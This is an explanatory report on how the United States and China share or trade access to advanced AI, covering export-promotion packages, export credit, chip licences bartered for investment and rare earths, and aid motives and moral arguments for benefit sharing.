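- **National champions.** In exceptional cases a foreign company may be the main supplier of hardware or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. GPPi's example is the French developer Mistral, which could supply the models for a package aimed at France while American companies supplied the rest.

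The national champion rule is a concession to governments that want some AI of their own. It also gives a successful local company a stake in an American-led system, but it does not help that company lead a package for a third country.

The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more. The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. It named the first 33 packages on November 16, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then the scheme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, because a September executive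 order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government's vocabulary.

The software company Salesforce leads one of the 33. Its package runs on the company's own cloud architecture on American infrastructure and includes a data-management system, models from Salesforce and other developers, and a platform for building AI agents.

Applications for "on-demand" consortia were due to open on November 30. These consortia form around a single foreign opportunity and need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. A company that makes a medical application, for instance, could seek support for a sale to one health ministry without first finding partners to provide chips and data centres.

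### What designation is worth

Once the Commerce Department selects, or "designates", a package, American diplomats and trade officials can present it to foreign buyers and introduce the sellers to foreign governments. The companies may also get priority when they apply for export licences and when the department refers them to federal lenders.

The International Trade Administration promised only that a designated package will receive "one or more" of these benefits, when officials judge that this serves American interests. Designation doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan, any particular form of advocacy or a customer. The department can also support a competing package or a company outside the programme.

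GPPi expects much of the programme's effort to go to large, contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Three days after the department named the packages, its November 2026 chip rule required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia. The rule made priority in licensing more valuable in those two countries, and it meant that the same department was both requiring licences and offering selected companies help in getting them.

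### Would the deals have happened anyway?

The most common criticism of the programme is that it may reward companies for sales they would have made without it. Economists use the term "additionality" for the difference that support makes. If a government backs ten deals worth $100 million each, and eight would have gone ahead anyway, officials can announce $1 billion of exports, but the support caused only $200 million of them.

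Just Security sees early signs of this problem. The first project that officials marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy from American suppliers. GPPi reports similar doubts about whether AI companies need the help, since their worldwide sales channels seem to work well. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

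Official totals don't show how many deals depended on government support. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with $383 billion in deals since January 20, 2025, compared with $73.4 billion in the same part of the Biden administration. The figure isn't specific to AI, and it counts deals that companies won with official support, including any they would have won without it.

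Just Security proposes a stricter test, in which each applicant would name the specific obstacle blocking a deal and explain how the government could remove it, and officials would scrutinise the answer. Officials would also concentrate on large countries that might otherwise choose Chinese systems. CNAS had likewise recommended spending scarce money on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American strategic interests warrant. The department instead let applicants choose the markets and explained its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. GPPi warns that so much discretion leaves room for cronyism.

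The programme's defenders have some good replies. The call for proposals touches on additionality, since applicants have a stronger case where American engagement "can materially influence decisions" between American technology and that of a country of concern. Closer ties with allies are also a stated aim of the programme, so the South Korean project might serve a purpose even if it added nothing to exports. Introductions cost taxpayers little, so wasting one matters less than wasting a grant. Priority in licensing is harder to defend, because other applicants may have to wait longer.

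Just Security concedes that the deals that most need a government's help are also the most likely to become "white elephants" with no sustainable business. An official who avoids every deal that could succeed alone will end up supporting bad ones. The best candidates for support are sound projects with one obstacle that only a government can remove, such as a foreign rule on where data must be stored.

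By that standard, the on-demand consortia are the more promising half of the programme, because officials can assess whether a particular sale to a particular ministry needs help. They cannot assess this for a pre-set package until it has a buyer.

The US government's name on a package may even put buyers off. Many governments want American technology without looking dependent on Washington, and domestic critics can easily attack an officially branded package. GPPi contrasts the programme's "buy American" message with the language of partnership in Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains. Just Security proposes letting the foreign government describe what it needs and then choose among competing American bids. This approach would make lock-in to any one company less likely, and a wary government might find it easier to accept.

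### How export credit works

Finance is potentially the most powerful form of support. An export credit agency is a government body that lends to foreign buyers of its country's goods, or insures or guarantees loans from private banks. In the United States, this agency is the Export-Import Bank (EXIM).

A Kenyan telecoms company, for example, might want to borrow $100 million for an American-equipped data centre. A private bank might ask for 12% interest because the company could default. If the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) guarantees the loan, the private bank bears little of the risk and might accept 7%, which saves the borrower $5 million in the first year, minus EXIM's fee. The guarantee costs American taxpayers nothing unless the borrower fails to pay. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) explains that insurance and guarantees suit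 shorter deals for products such as cloud systems, while a foreign data centre could receive a long-term loan.

EXIM requires a "reasonable assurance of repayment" even for AI exports, so the borrower still has to be creditworthy. Export credit can therefore help a solvent company in a country that banks consider risky, but it does little for the poorest governments, which couldn't repay the loan at any realistic interest rate.

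EXIM lent nearly $8 million for AI between 2020 and 2023, although in 2019 Congress had made AI one of the bank's priorities for competing with China. EXIM (2025) then pledged to use all its financing tools for the new export programme, and in May 2026 it launched an initiative called ExportAI, since renamed ExportSI. EXIM (2026) spoke of "potentially billions in financing" but named no borrower or loan in the announcement.

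The initiative mainly relaxes EXIM's rules on American content. Exporters can submit a simple statement instead of a detailed certificate of where each part came from. For exports that Commerce has designated, the bank can also count some foreign-made parts when it calculates how much to lend, which matters for AI because so much of the hardware comes from Asia. In EXIM's illustration, this change adds more than $80 million, or roughly a third, to the support available. Nextgov/FCW reported that an early summary didn't address chips. The bank now lists them among the eligible products.

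The looser content rules weaken the jobs motive. If EXIM finances more foreign parts to win a contract from a Chinese competitor, some of its support goes to factories outside the United States. The bank apparently accepts this for the sake of market share.

The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports with billions in EXIM* puts EXIM's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion. The amounts below measure different things, but they give a sense of scale.

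| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nearly $8 million | EXIM's lending for AI, 2020 to 2023 |
| More than $100 billion | EXIM's unused capacity to lend for exports of any kind |
| More than $750 billion | Expected infrastructure spending by the biggest American AI companies in 2026 |

Companies that can spend so much don't need EXIM's money for themselves, but their customers may, so EXIM's help is least redundant when it lends to the buyers. It is uncertain whether the bank can make such loans for long. *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Congress has to decide in December 2026 whether to renew EXIM's mandate or let the agency close.

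### China's state-backed offer

Chinese companies also sell bundles. According to CNAS, Alibaba and Huawei offer "AI in a box" packages that combine Huawei chips, Alibaba cloud services and trained models. Like the American packages, they are meant for buyers who would struggle to put a system together themselves. China also has its own organization for AI diplomacy, the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

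Chinese state banks were financing digital infrastructure abroad well before the current AI boom. In 2021, for example, Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. Concessional loans from the Export-Import Bank of China have commonly charged about 2% interest over 15 to 20 years, and have required the borrower to make at least half of its purchases from China. The US threshold for hardware is close to this, at 51%, but it applies to the companies that want to sell rather than to the buyer.

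EXIM can't easily match such terms because the United States, unlike China, belongs to an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) arrangement that sets minimum interest rates for official export loans. On a $100 million loan, a rate three percentage points lower saves the buyer $3 million in the first year, which may be enough to make it accept a slower chip. Chinese state lenders publish little about individual loans, so a reliable total for their AI lending is hard to establish. That total could easily exceed EXIM's few million dollars before 2024, since a single government data centre can cost more than that.

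Chinese companies can't make enough advanced chips, which probably limits the country's AI exports more than money does. CNAS says the companies have reserved their limited production for customers at home. Just Security expects China to compensate by combining the chips it can spare with wider digital infrastructure and state support that American firms struggle to match. A buyer may well prefer that offer if it needs a modest data centre, a mobile network and a cheap loan more than the best AI.

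American export controls help American exporters by keeping China, a competitor, short of goods to sell. CNAS warned in December 2025 that large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would weaken this advantage by making it easier for China to export its own advanced chips. The Trump administration made limited sales possible in January 2026, but Nextgov/FCW reported in May that few appeared to have taken place.

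## AI access traded for investment, energy and minerals

Many foreign buyers of advanced AI chips need an American export licence as well as money. A government that controls licences can ask for something in return, such as investment in its own economy, electricity for its companies' data centres or minerals that its industry lacks. The provider barters access to AI for something that the recipient has and few others can supply, whereas in an export drive it sells access as a product.

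Barter is usually added to an ordinary sale. Suppose a Gulf investment fund buys $1 billion of chips from Nvidia, but the US government will license the shipment only if the fund also invests $1 billion in American data centres. The fund pays Nvidia for the chips, and the two governments also exchange permission for investment. Aid differs from both sales and barter because the recipient owes nothing specific in return, though the donor may hope for gratitude.

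The second payment costs the fund much less than $1 billion, because the fund owns the data centres it pays for. If they earn 6% a year and the fund could have earned 8% elsewhere, the licence costs it $20 million a year in lost returns. The licence costs it nothing if it would have invested in America anyway.

Licences are worth bargaining for partly because they take a long time to get. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, and 56% reported review times averaging more than 180 days (*Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*).

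### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have capital, land and cheap energy, but they don't make advanced chips. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Under preliminary terms reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

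In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones to stop chips from reaching China. The first licences reportedly followed that autumn, after the UAE had made firm plans to match them dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. American cloud companies also benefit, because they can run chips on Gulf electricity while they wait for grid connections in the United States.

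Saudi Arabia struck a similar bargain in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. He raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and the two governments signed an AI partnership. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of what the preliminary terms would have given it in a single year.

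The headline pledges are hard to take literally. The UAE has promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, which would mean investing about a quarter of its economic output in the United States each year. Its funds could get closer to that figure by counting investments they would have made anyway, which is the additionality problem again, now on the recipient's side. The promise to match data centres is more meaningful because officials can check it by comparing one building with another.

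Both countries still depend on Washington for new chips in late 2026. The November rule restored an older licence requirement for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster explain, and both Gulf states belong to one of them. The rule also requires a licence for data centres with Chinese customers, starting at the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A campus meant for hundreds of thousands of chips would far exceed that threshold, so giving up most Chinese business is part of what the two states trade for American chips.

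### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. The UAE, Qatar and India followed early in 2026, and Germany and the EU joined in June, according to GPPi.

Most members supply something that the American AI industry needs. Australia mines critical minerals, South Korea makes memory chips, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany supplies the mirrors and lasers for them. The United States wants to protect these supplies from Chinese pressure. China put such pressure on Japan in January 2026 by restricting exports, and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78% in the first two months, according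 to CSIS.

In a declaration that is not legally binding, members agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chipmaking and logistics, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration mentions building trusted technology together but does not guarantee any member a quantity of chips, an exemption from licensing or continued use of American models.

Events since then suggest that membership guarantees little. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet the November 2026 rule required a licence for advanced chips going there. The June order against Anthropic, issued the same month Germany and the EU signed, made no exception for allies.

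Pax Silica is therefore a much looser exchange than the Gulf agreements. Its members cooperate now in the hope of better treatment later. GPPi expects any US administration to use access as both "a carrot and stick" as long as American laboratories stay ahead. Europe's best protection may be its position in the supply chain, since Washington has reason to treat ASML's home market well whether or not the EU has signed a declaration.

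### Chips for rare earths

China is the hardest case because the recipient is also the provider's main rival. China can offer rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles. It refines most of the world's supply.

CSIS describes how the United States and China came to trade chips for rare earths. In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China put several rare earths under export control. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's AI chips, China stopped rare-earth exports entirely. Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security. In June, China agreed to license rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions and allow licensed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had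 weakened to comply with earlier controls.

The same thing happened that autumn. In late September, Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies it had already blacklisted. Two weeks later, China announced much wider controls, which would have covered products made in other countries with Chinese rare earths. After talks in Busan, South Korea, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

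President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The link to minerals is less certain here than in June. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) places the decision after the trade negotiations, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also spent months lobbying for it.

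### The US government's share

The US government also takes a share of the revenue from these sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China. For the H200, its share rose to as much as 25%, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

The government collects this share through a 25% import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January 2026 licensing rule from BIS requires an independent laboratory to test samples in the United States before export. The chips therefore enter the country on their way to China, and the government charges the tariff when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

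Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it raised about $600 million. That revenue is useful but small compared with the national security interests the government says are at stake.

### How many chips reached China

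The sales started late and soon stopped. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The first official confirmation of shipments came at a hearing on July 14, Legis1 reported. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent.

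Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps secret. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that officials had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Tencent and ByteDance, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 150,000. Alibaba could buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

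EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips*, notes that the records mark these chips as "Approved, not shipped". But the tables date from May 11, two months before officials confirmed any shipments, so they don't show how many chips arrived later.

By then Beijing was delaying the trade. The table lists the available figures, which come from different dates and cover different groups of chips.

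| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million from Nvidia and AMD |
| US officials approved, same period | 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Beijing might admit in total, as of July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Obtained by each of several big internet companies | About 10,000 H200s |

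Reuters got the Hong Kong figure from two unnamed people, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales in that quarter, or the estimate is too high. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip's export can be complete while Beijing still refuses to let it into the mainland.

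### Whether licensed sales count as benefit sharing

A licence to sell H200 chips to Alibaba seems to meet GovAI's definition of benefit sharing, because Alibaba gets the chips sooner than it would under a ban.

But Washington created the ban. If lifting one's own restriction counts as sharing, any government could qualify by banning all exports and then allowing a few. Compared with an open market, Chinese buyers have fewer chips to choose from, wait longer and may pay more because of the tariff. The US government gives them no discount, loan or training. It charges for allowing part of a trade that companies wanted to conduct anyway.

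The definition therefore needs a baseline, and the sensible one is what the recipient could have bought if the provider had neither helped nor interfered. By that standard, licensed sales to China are restricted trade. Most of the Gulf sales are too, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia could buy Nvidia's chips freely until Washington began restricting sales in 2023. The licences are still useful to the recipients. A country that faces a ban is better off with an exception, and 75,000 H200s would make a real difference to any company that obtained them.

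### The case for selling to a rival

Jensen Huang argued that America is better off if China depends on American chips than if China goes without them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put this more crudely in 2025, saying the aim was to sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). This applies the lock-in argument to a rival, with the added hope that Huawei would lose the customers it needs to improve its own chips.

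Supporters of sales add that a ban hasn't stopped Chinese progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, after more than two years of controls. Phenomenal World argues that either DeepSeek managed without restricted American chips, which made the ban pointless, or it obtained them, which meant the ban had failed. But a ban that some chips evade could still slow a rival down. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive in smaller numbers, and the release of one strong model doesn't show how many others a laboratory lacked the compute to train.

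Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By late October 2026, according to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

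But Lutnick's remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. In 2026, Beijing reportedly planned to admit a limited number of H200s for training models and steer companies towards Chinese chips for running them. This would let Chinese companies benefit from American chips now while keeping most of the market for domestic suppliers. A plan to make a country dependent on foreign chips is unlikely to work once its government knows about the plan and can block imports.

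The other argument for sales is that they pay for American research. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter equalled about 4% of the $57 billion it earned from all customers in the same quarter a year earlier. A company of that size can fund its research without sales to China. The argument would be stronger if China bought all 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell, but neither government has been willing to allow that.

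### The case against

Opponents say a chip sale gives up a lasting advantage for a single payment. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that such sales "transfer permanent capabilities" to data centres beyond American control and help to fund China's efforts to end its dependence, which Beijing will pursue in any case. "Permanent" is too strong, since chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, but an H200 can do useful work for years.

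Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, with more memory, so if Beijing released the reported Hong Kong stockpile of H200s, China would add about 30% to that total. The H200 also has capabilities that Chinese chips can't yet match, particularly in training.

The other worry is that the chips could help the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some buyers only after officials had approved their licences. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could greatly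 help its AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). This evidence does not prove that any particular licensed chip served the Chinese military.

Chung would rent computing time to Chinese companies rather than sell them chips, because the American owner could cut them off in a crisis. The November 2026 rule makes renting harder. Washington has thus restricted the form of access it could most easily withdraw, while it can still approve, case by case, sales of H200 chips that it can't take back.

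CSIS objects to bargaining over export controls at all. When a government calls a control essential to national security and then trades it away, allies have less reason to adopt the same control if it hurts their own companies. Reopening sales also may not undo the harm. According to CSIS, the United States lifted its restriction on chip-design software within weeks, but China had already moved money to Chinese suppliers and kept pushing for self-sufficiency afterwards.

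The case against selling is stronger on the evidence so far. Each H200 adds computing power that China is short of, while the promised dependence on American chips requires Beijing's consent, which it has refused. The damage has probably been modest, mainly because Beijing turned away so many chips. Rare earths are the best thing the United States got in return, because American factories needed them at once and a new mine or refinery takes years to build.

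### The terms that barter produces

Governments that don't trust each other avoid delivering first, so they tie each step to a matching one by the other side. The UAE's licences depend on investment in America, and its data centres at home depend on data centres of equal size in America. China and the United States suspended their controls together. A commercial customer can usually buy more chips by paying more, but under barter a recipient has to supply more of whatever the provider asked for, and the provider has to still want it.

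Barter also leads to constant renegotiation, because the value of each side's contribution changes. Rare earths will be worth less to the United States once it can refine its own, and an H200 will be worth less to China as Huawei's chips improve. In September 2026, the two governments extended the Busan arrangement, which was due to expire on November 10, by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". China prolonged its rare-earth waivers to match, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 but reached no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin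 Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

A country can barter for AI access only if it has something the provider wants. Malawi has no trillion-dollar investment fund, gigawatts of spare power or chip industry, and its need for AI doesn't improve its bargaining position. Some poor countries do have something to offer. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, mines most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. But most Congolese have no electricity, so the government might do better to ask for power stations than for chips.

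## Aid for development and aid for influence

A country with nothing to barter may still receive AI as aid. Some donors give to relieve poverty and send aid where need is greatest. Others give to win the recipient government's support, for example in votes at the United Nations. Most donors have both motives.

The 32 donors in the OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC), mostly rich countries, gave at least $200 billion in aid in 2022, according to *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024). China committed more than $50 billion a year on average between 2000 and 2017. AI accounts for very little of this so far, so most of what researchers know about donors' motives comes from older kinds of aid, such as roads, clinics and food.

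### How researchers infer a donor's motives

Nearly every donor says it wants to help the poor, so researchers look at who receives the money. For example, two countries might have equal populations, but one has an average income of $1,000 and usually votes against the donor at the UN, while the other has an average income of $4,000 and usually votes with the donor. If the donor gives the richer country twice as much, need cannot be the reason. Real countries differ in many ways at once, so researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates how aid changes with one characteristic while holding the others constant.

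Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, applied this method to aid from a range of donors. They found that political and strategic considerations shaped aid as much as the recipients' poverty and policies did. Former colonies and political allies received especially large amounts. Among otherwise similar countries, those that became democracies also received more. Companies investing abroad paid more attention than donors did to economic conditions such as secure property rights.

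Dreher and colleagues report how large the political effect was. Suppose a country moves from the middle of the field to voting with the United States more often than about five recipients in six. Alesina and Dollar's estimates imply that it would receive 78% more American aid. (In an earlier working paper, Alesina and Dollar wrote that politics mattered "much more than" need and policy. The published version is more cautious.)

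This pattern shows favouritism but can't show that aid changes votes, since a government may vote with the United States because the two agree. It is also unclear whether donors give to poor countries out of charity or because poor governments are cheaper to influence than rich ones.

### What a Security Council seat is worth

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, separate a country's need for aid from its political value to donors. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise military action. Five of its 15 members are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. When a developing country joins, its vote becomes more valuable to donors, but the country is about as poor as it was the year before. If its aid rises when it joins and falls when it leaves, the donor is probably paying for influence.

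They collected figures on American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, about 5,400 yearly observations, and compared each country with itself in other years. Leaving out some controls, the equation was:

ln(aid) = b × seat + country effect + year effect + regional trend

"Seat" equals 1 while a country is on the council and 0 otherwise. The country effect absorbs anything permanent about the country, such as its colonial history, and the year effect absorbs worldwide changes in aid. The estimate of b was 0.466. Because the equation uses logarithms, aid to a country on the council was e^0.466, or 1.59, times its usual level, a rise of 59%. For a country receiving the sample's average of $26 million a year, the increase would be about $16 million. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8%.

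The average increase in American aid is only weakly significant, and the average increase in UN aid could easily be due to chance. The timing is much better evidence. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, they got nearly 170% more American aid and 53% more UN aid. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead and can't know whether a war will break out during their term, so which of them serve in busy years is close to random.

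American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, and it returned to roughly its old level after the term ended. This pattern counts against the more charitable explanation that a seat merely helps a poor country publicise its needs, because those needs would remain after the country left.

Donors can also withdraw aid as punishment, as the United States did after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Later research reviewed by Dreher and colleagues found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received more aid from the United States, and more from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, only in years when they voted with the United States every time.

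The rise in UN aid seems to have come mainly through UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence. A donor can therefore pursue its own interests through an international body, which matters for proposals to finance AI through the UN.

### Does aid achieve what donors want?

Economists usually judge aid by whether it makes recipients richer, but Dreher and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test when the donor had another aim. They reviewed studies of who gets aid to work out what donors want, and studies of aid's effects to see whether donors get it.

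Need matters to donors, but not very much. Each year from 1960 to 2013, the poorest fifth of countries received only about 2% to 5% of aid. One study in the review calculated that donors could lift nearly twice as many people out of poverty if they allocated aid by the number of poor people in each country. Within countries, projects tend to go to the richer regions. World Bank project leaders told one researcher that aid works better in poor or remote areas, but that they avoid these places because projects there are harder to carry out. AI projects will probably be even more concentrated in capital cities, since they need electricity, a good internet connection and engineers.

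The review finds that Western aid has had little or no effect on economic growth. The estimated effects of Chinese aid are larger, though fewer researchers have studied it. Aid is more effective at advancing donors' own interests. Each dollar of German aid was associated with an extra 83 cents of German exports to the recipients. The review also finds consistent evidence that aid affects how recipients vote in international bodies.

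That last finding needs care because aid and votes may also rise together when a donor rewards a government that would have voted the same way without the aid. The pattern is therefore not clear evidence that the donor wanted votes or that the aid won them. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that buying votes and rewarding them are very hard to tell apart, because donors and recipients deal with each other year after year.

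The evidence is also mixed on whether political motives make aid worse for the recipient. World Bank evaluators were less likely to rate a project well if the country received it while both serving on the Security Council and in an economic crisis. One likely reason is that a donor gets the recipient's vote long before anyone knows whether a school or clinic works, so it has less reason to insist on a good one. But Chinese aid to the home regions of African leaders, a clear case of favouritism, did as much for local growth as Chinese aid elsewhere.

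Even a well-meaning donor may not get what it pays for, because money is fungible, meaning it can replace other money. Suppose a health ministry has budgeted $5 million for an AI system that reads X-rays, and a donor offers to pay for it. The government accepts and spends its own $5 million on surveillance cameras. The donor will report a successful health project, although its money has in effect paid for the cameras.

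### The moral case for sharing by need

Studies of aid describe how donors behave, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, ask how donors should behave. They begin by contrasting two inventions. A family of London surgeons invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century while mothers and babies died. Volvo patented the modern seat belt in 1959 and let every carmaker use it free. They then give five arguments for sharing AI the way Volvo shared the seat belt.

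The first argument rests on human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, and if people can't get decent health care or schooling without a technology, they have a claim to it. When their own state fails them, the duty to provide it passes to others who can help. The main objection is that the claim ends once basic needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that few rights depend on AI yet.

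Their second argument appeals to beneficence, the duty to do good. Anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, whatever moral theory they hold. Critics reply that advanced AI is extremely expensive to build, so sharing it isn't a small sacrifice. Defenders answer that a sacrifice should be judged against the good it does. This will not persuade people who think morality limits how much anyone has to give up.

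The third argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither chose where to be born. On this view, fortunate people should help to even out the chances, and technology is a powerful way to do so. Many people agree that such a difference is unfair but deny that unfairness alone creates a duty for those who didn't cause it.

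The fourth argument is that knowledge is a common inheritance. AI companies build on centuries of mathematics, public data and the work of people all over the world, from teachers to miners, so they owe something in return. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning because people who merely happen to benefit from a public good haven't agreed to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies do more than happen to benefit, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

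Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the rules of the world economy favour rich countries, that nobody can opt out of them, and that those who gain from an unjust system share a responsibility to correct it. One objection is that this duty falls on the governments that write the rules, and that better trade rules would be a more direct remedy than cheap AI. They agree that the duty falls first on governments, but hold that when governments fail to act, it extends to others with the power to help, including technology companies.

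The arguments against letting inventors keep all the benefits are stronger than those about how much to share and with whom. A donor moved by human rights would start with Malawi, while one moved by the debt to contributors might start with Congolese miners. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that a company might meet its duty through ordinary sales if prices don't exclude too many people. But they insist on benefits that people can experience, so a free chatbot would not be enough in a village without electricity.

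### What recipients ask for

Many recipient governments put technological self-determination ahead of cheap access. A subsidised foreign chatbot can meet an urgent need without making the recipient any more self-reliant. Skills, local data and open-weight models help more with that, even if they take years to produce a useful service.

This view was prominent at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar argued there that countries need a chance to take part in the AI economy before anyone regulates them (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He added that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, "including China". This is reasonable for a country between two large neighbours, because having several partners makes it less dependent on each.

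Promoting self-determination conflicts with seeking influence more directly than meeting need does. A donor can gain a government's gratitude by feeding its people, but it can't easily keep influence over a government that has learned to manage without its help. Dennis and colleagues observe that using sharing as leverage looks like a harm to people who value self-determination and like a benefit to some who have geopolitical aims.

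But more control for a government isn't always good for its citizens. Officials can use AI to watch their opponents, and a ministry may want a prestigious national model when its clinics would gain more from an imported tool. A donor who cares about both aims could fund people and data that many local organisations can use, instead of a single government-run system.

### Where the money could come from

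Most proposals for sharing AI's profits would rely on companies' own promises, contributions to an international fund, or taxes that governments spend through their aid budgets.

The best-known promise is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. It would measure them against world economic output, now roughly $120 trillion a year, and pay at rising rates, much like income tax. The table applies the proposal's illustrative rates.

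| Part of annual profits | As a share of world output | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $200 billion would owe only $800 million. At $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion, nearly as much as all the DAC donors gave in 2022. The clause therefore raises very little unless AI makes one company richer than any in history. This also makes the clause attractive, because a promise that will probably cost nothing is easy to make. No leading AI company is known to have signed one.

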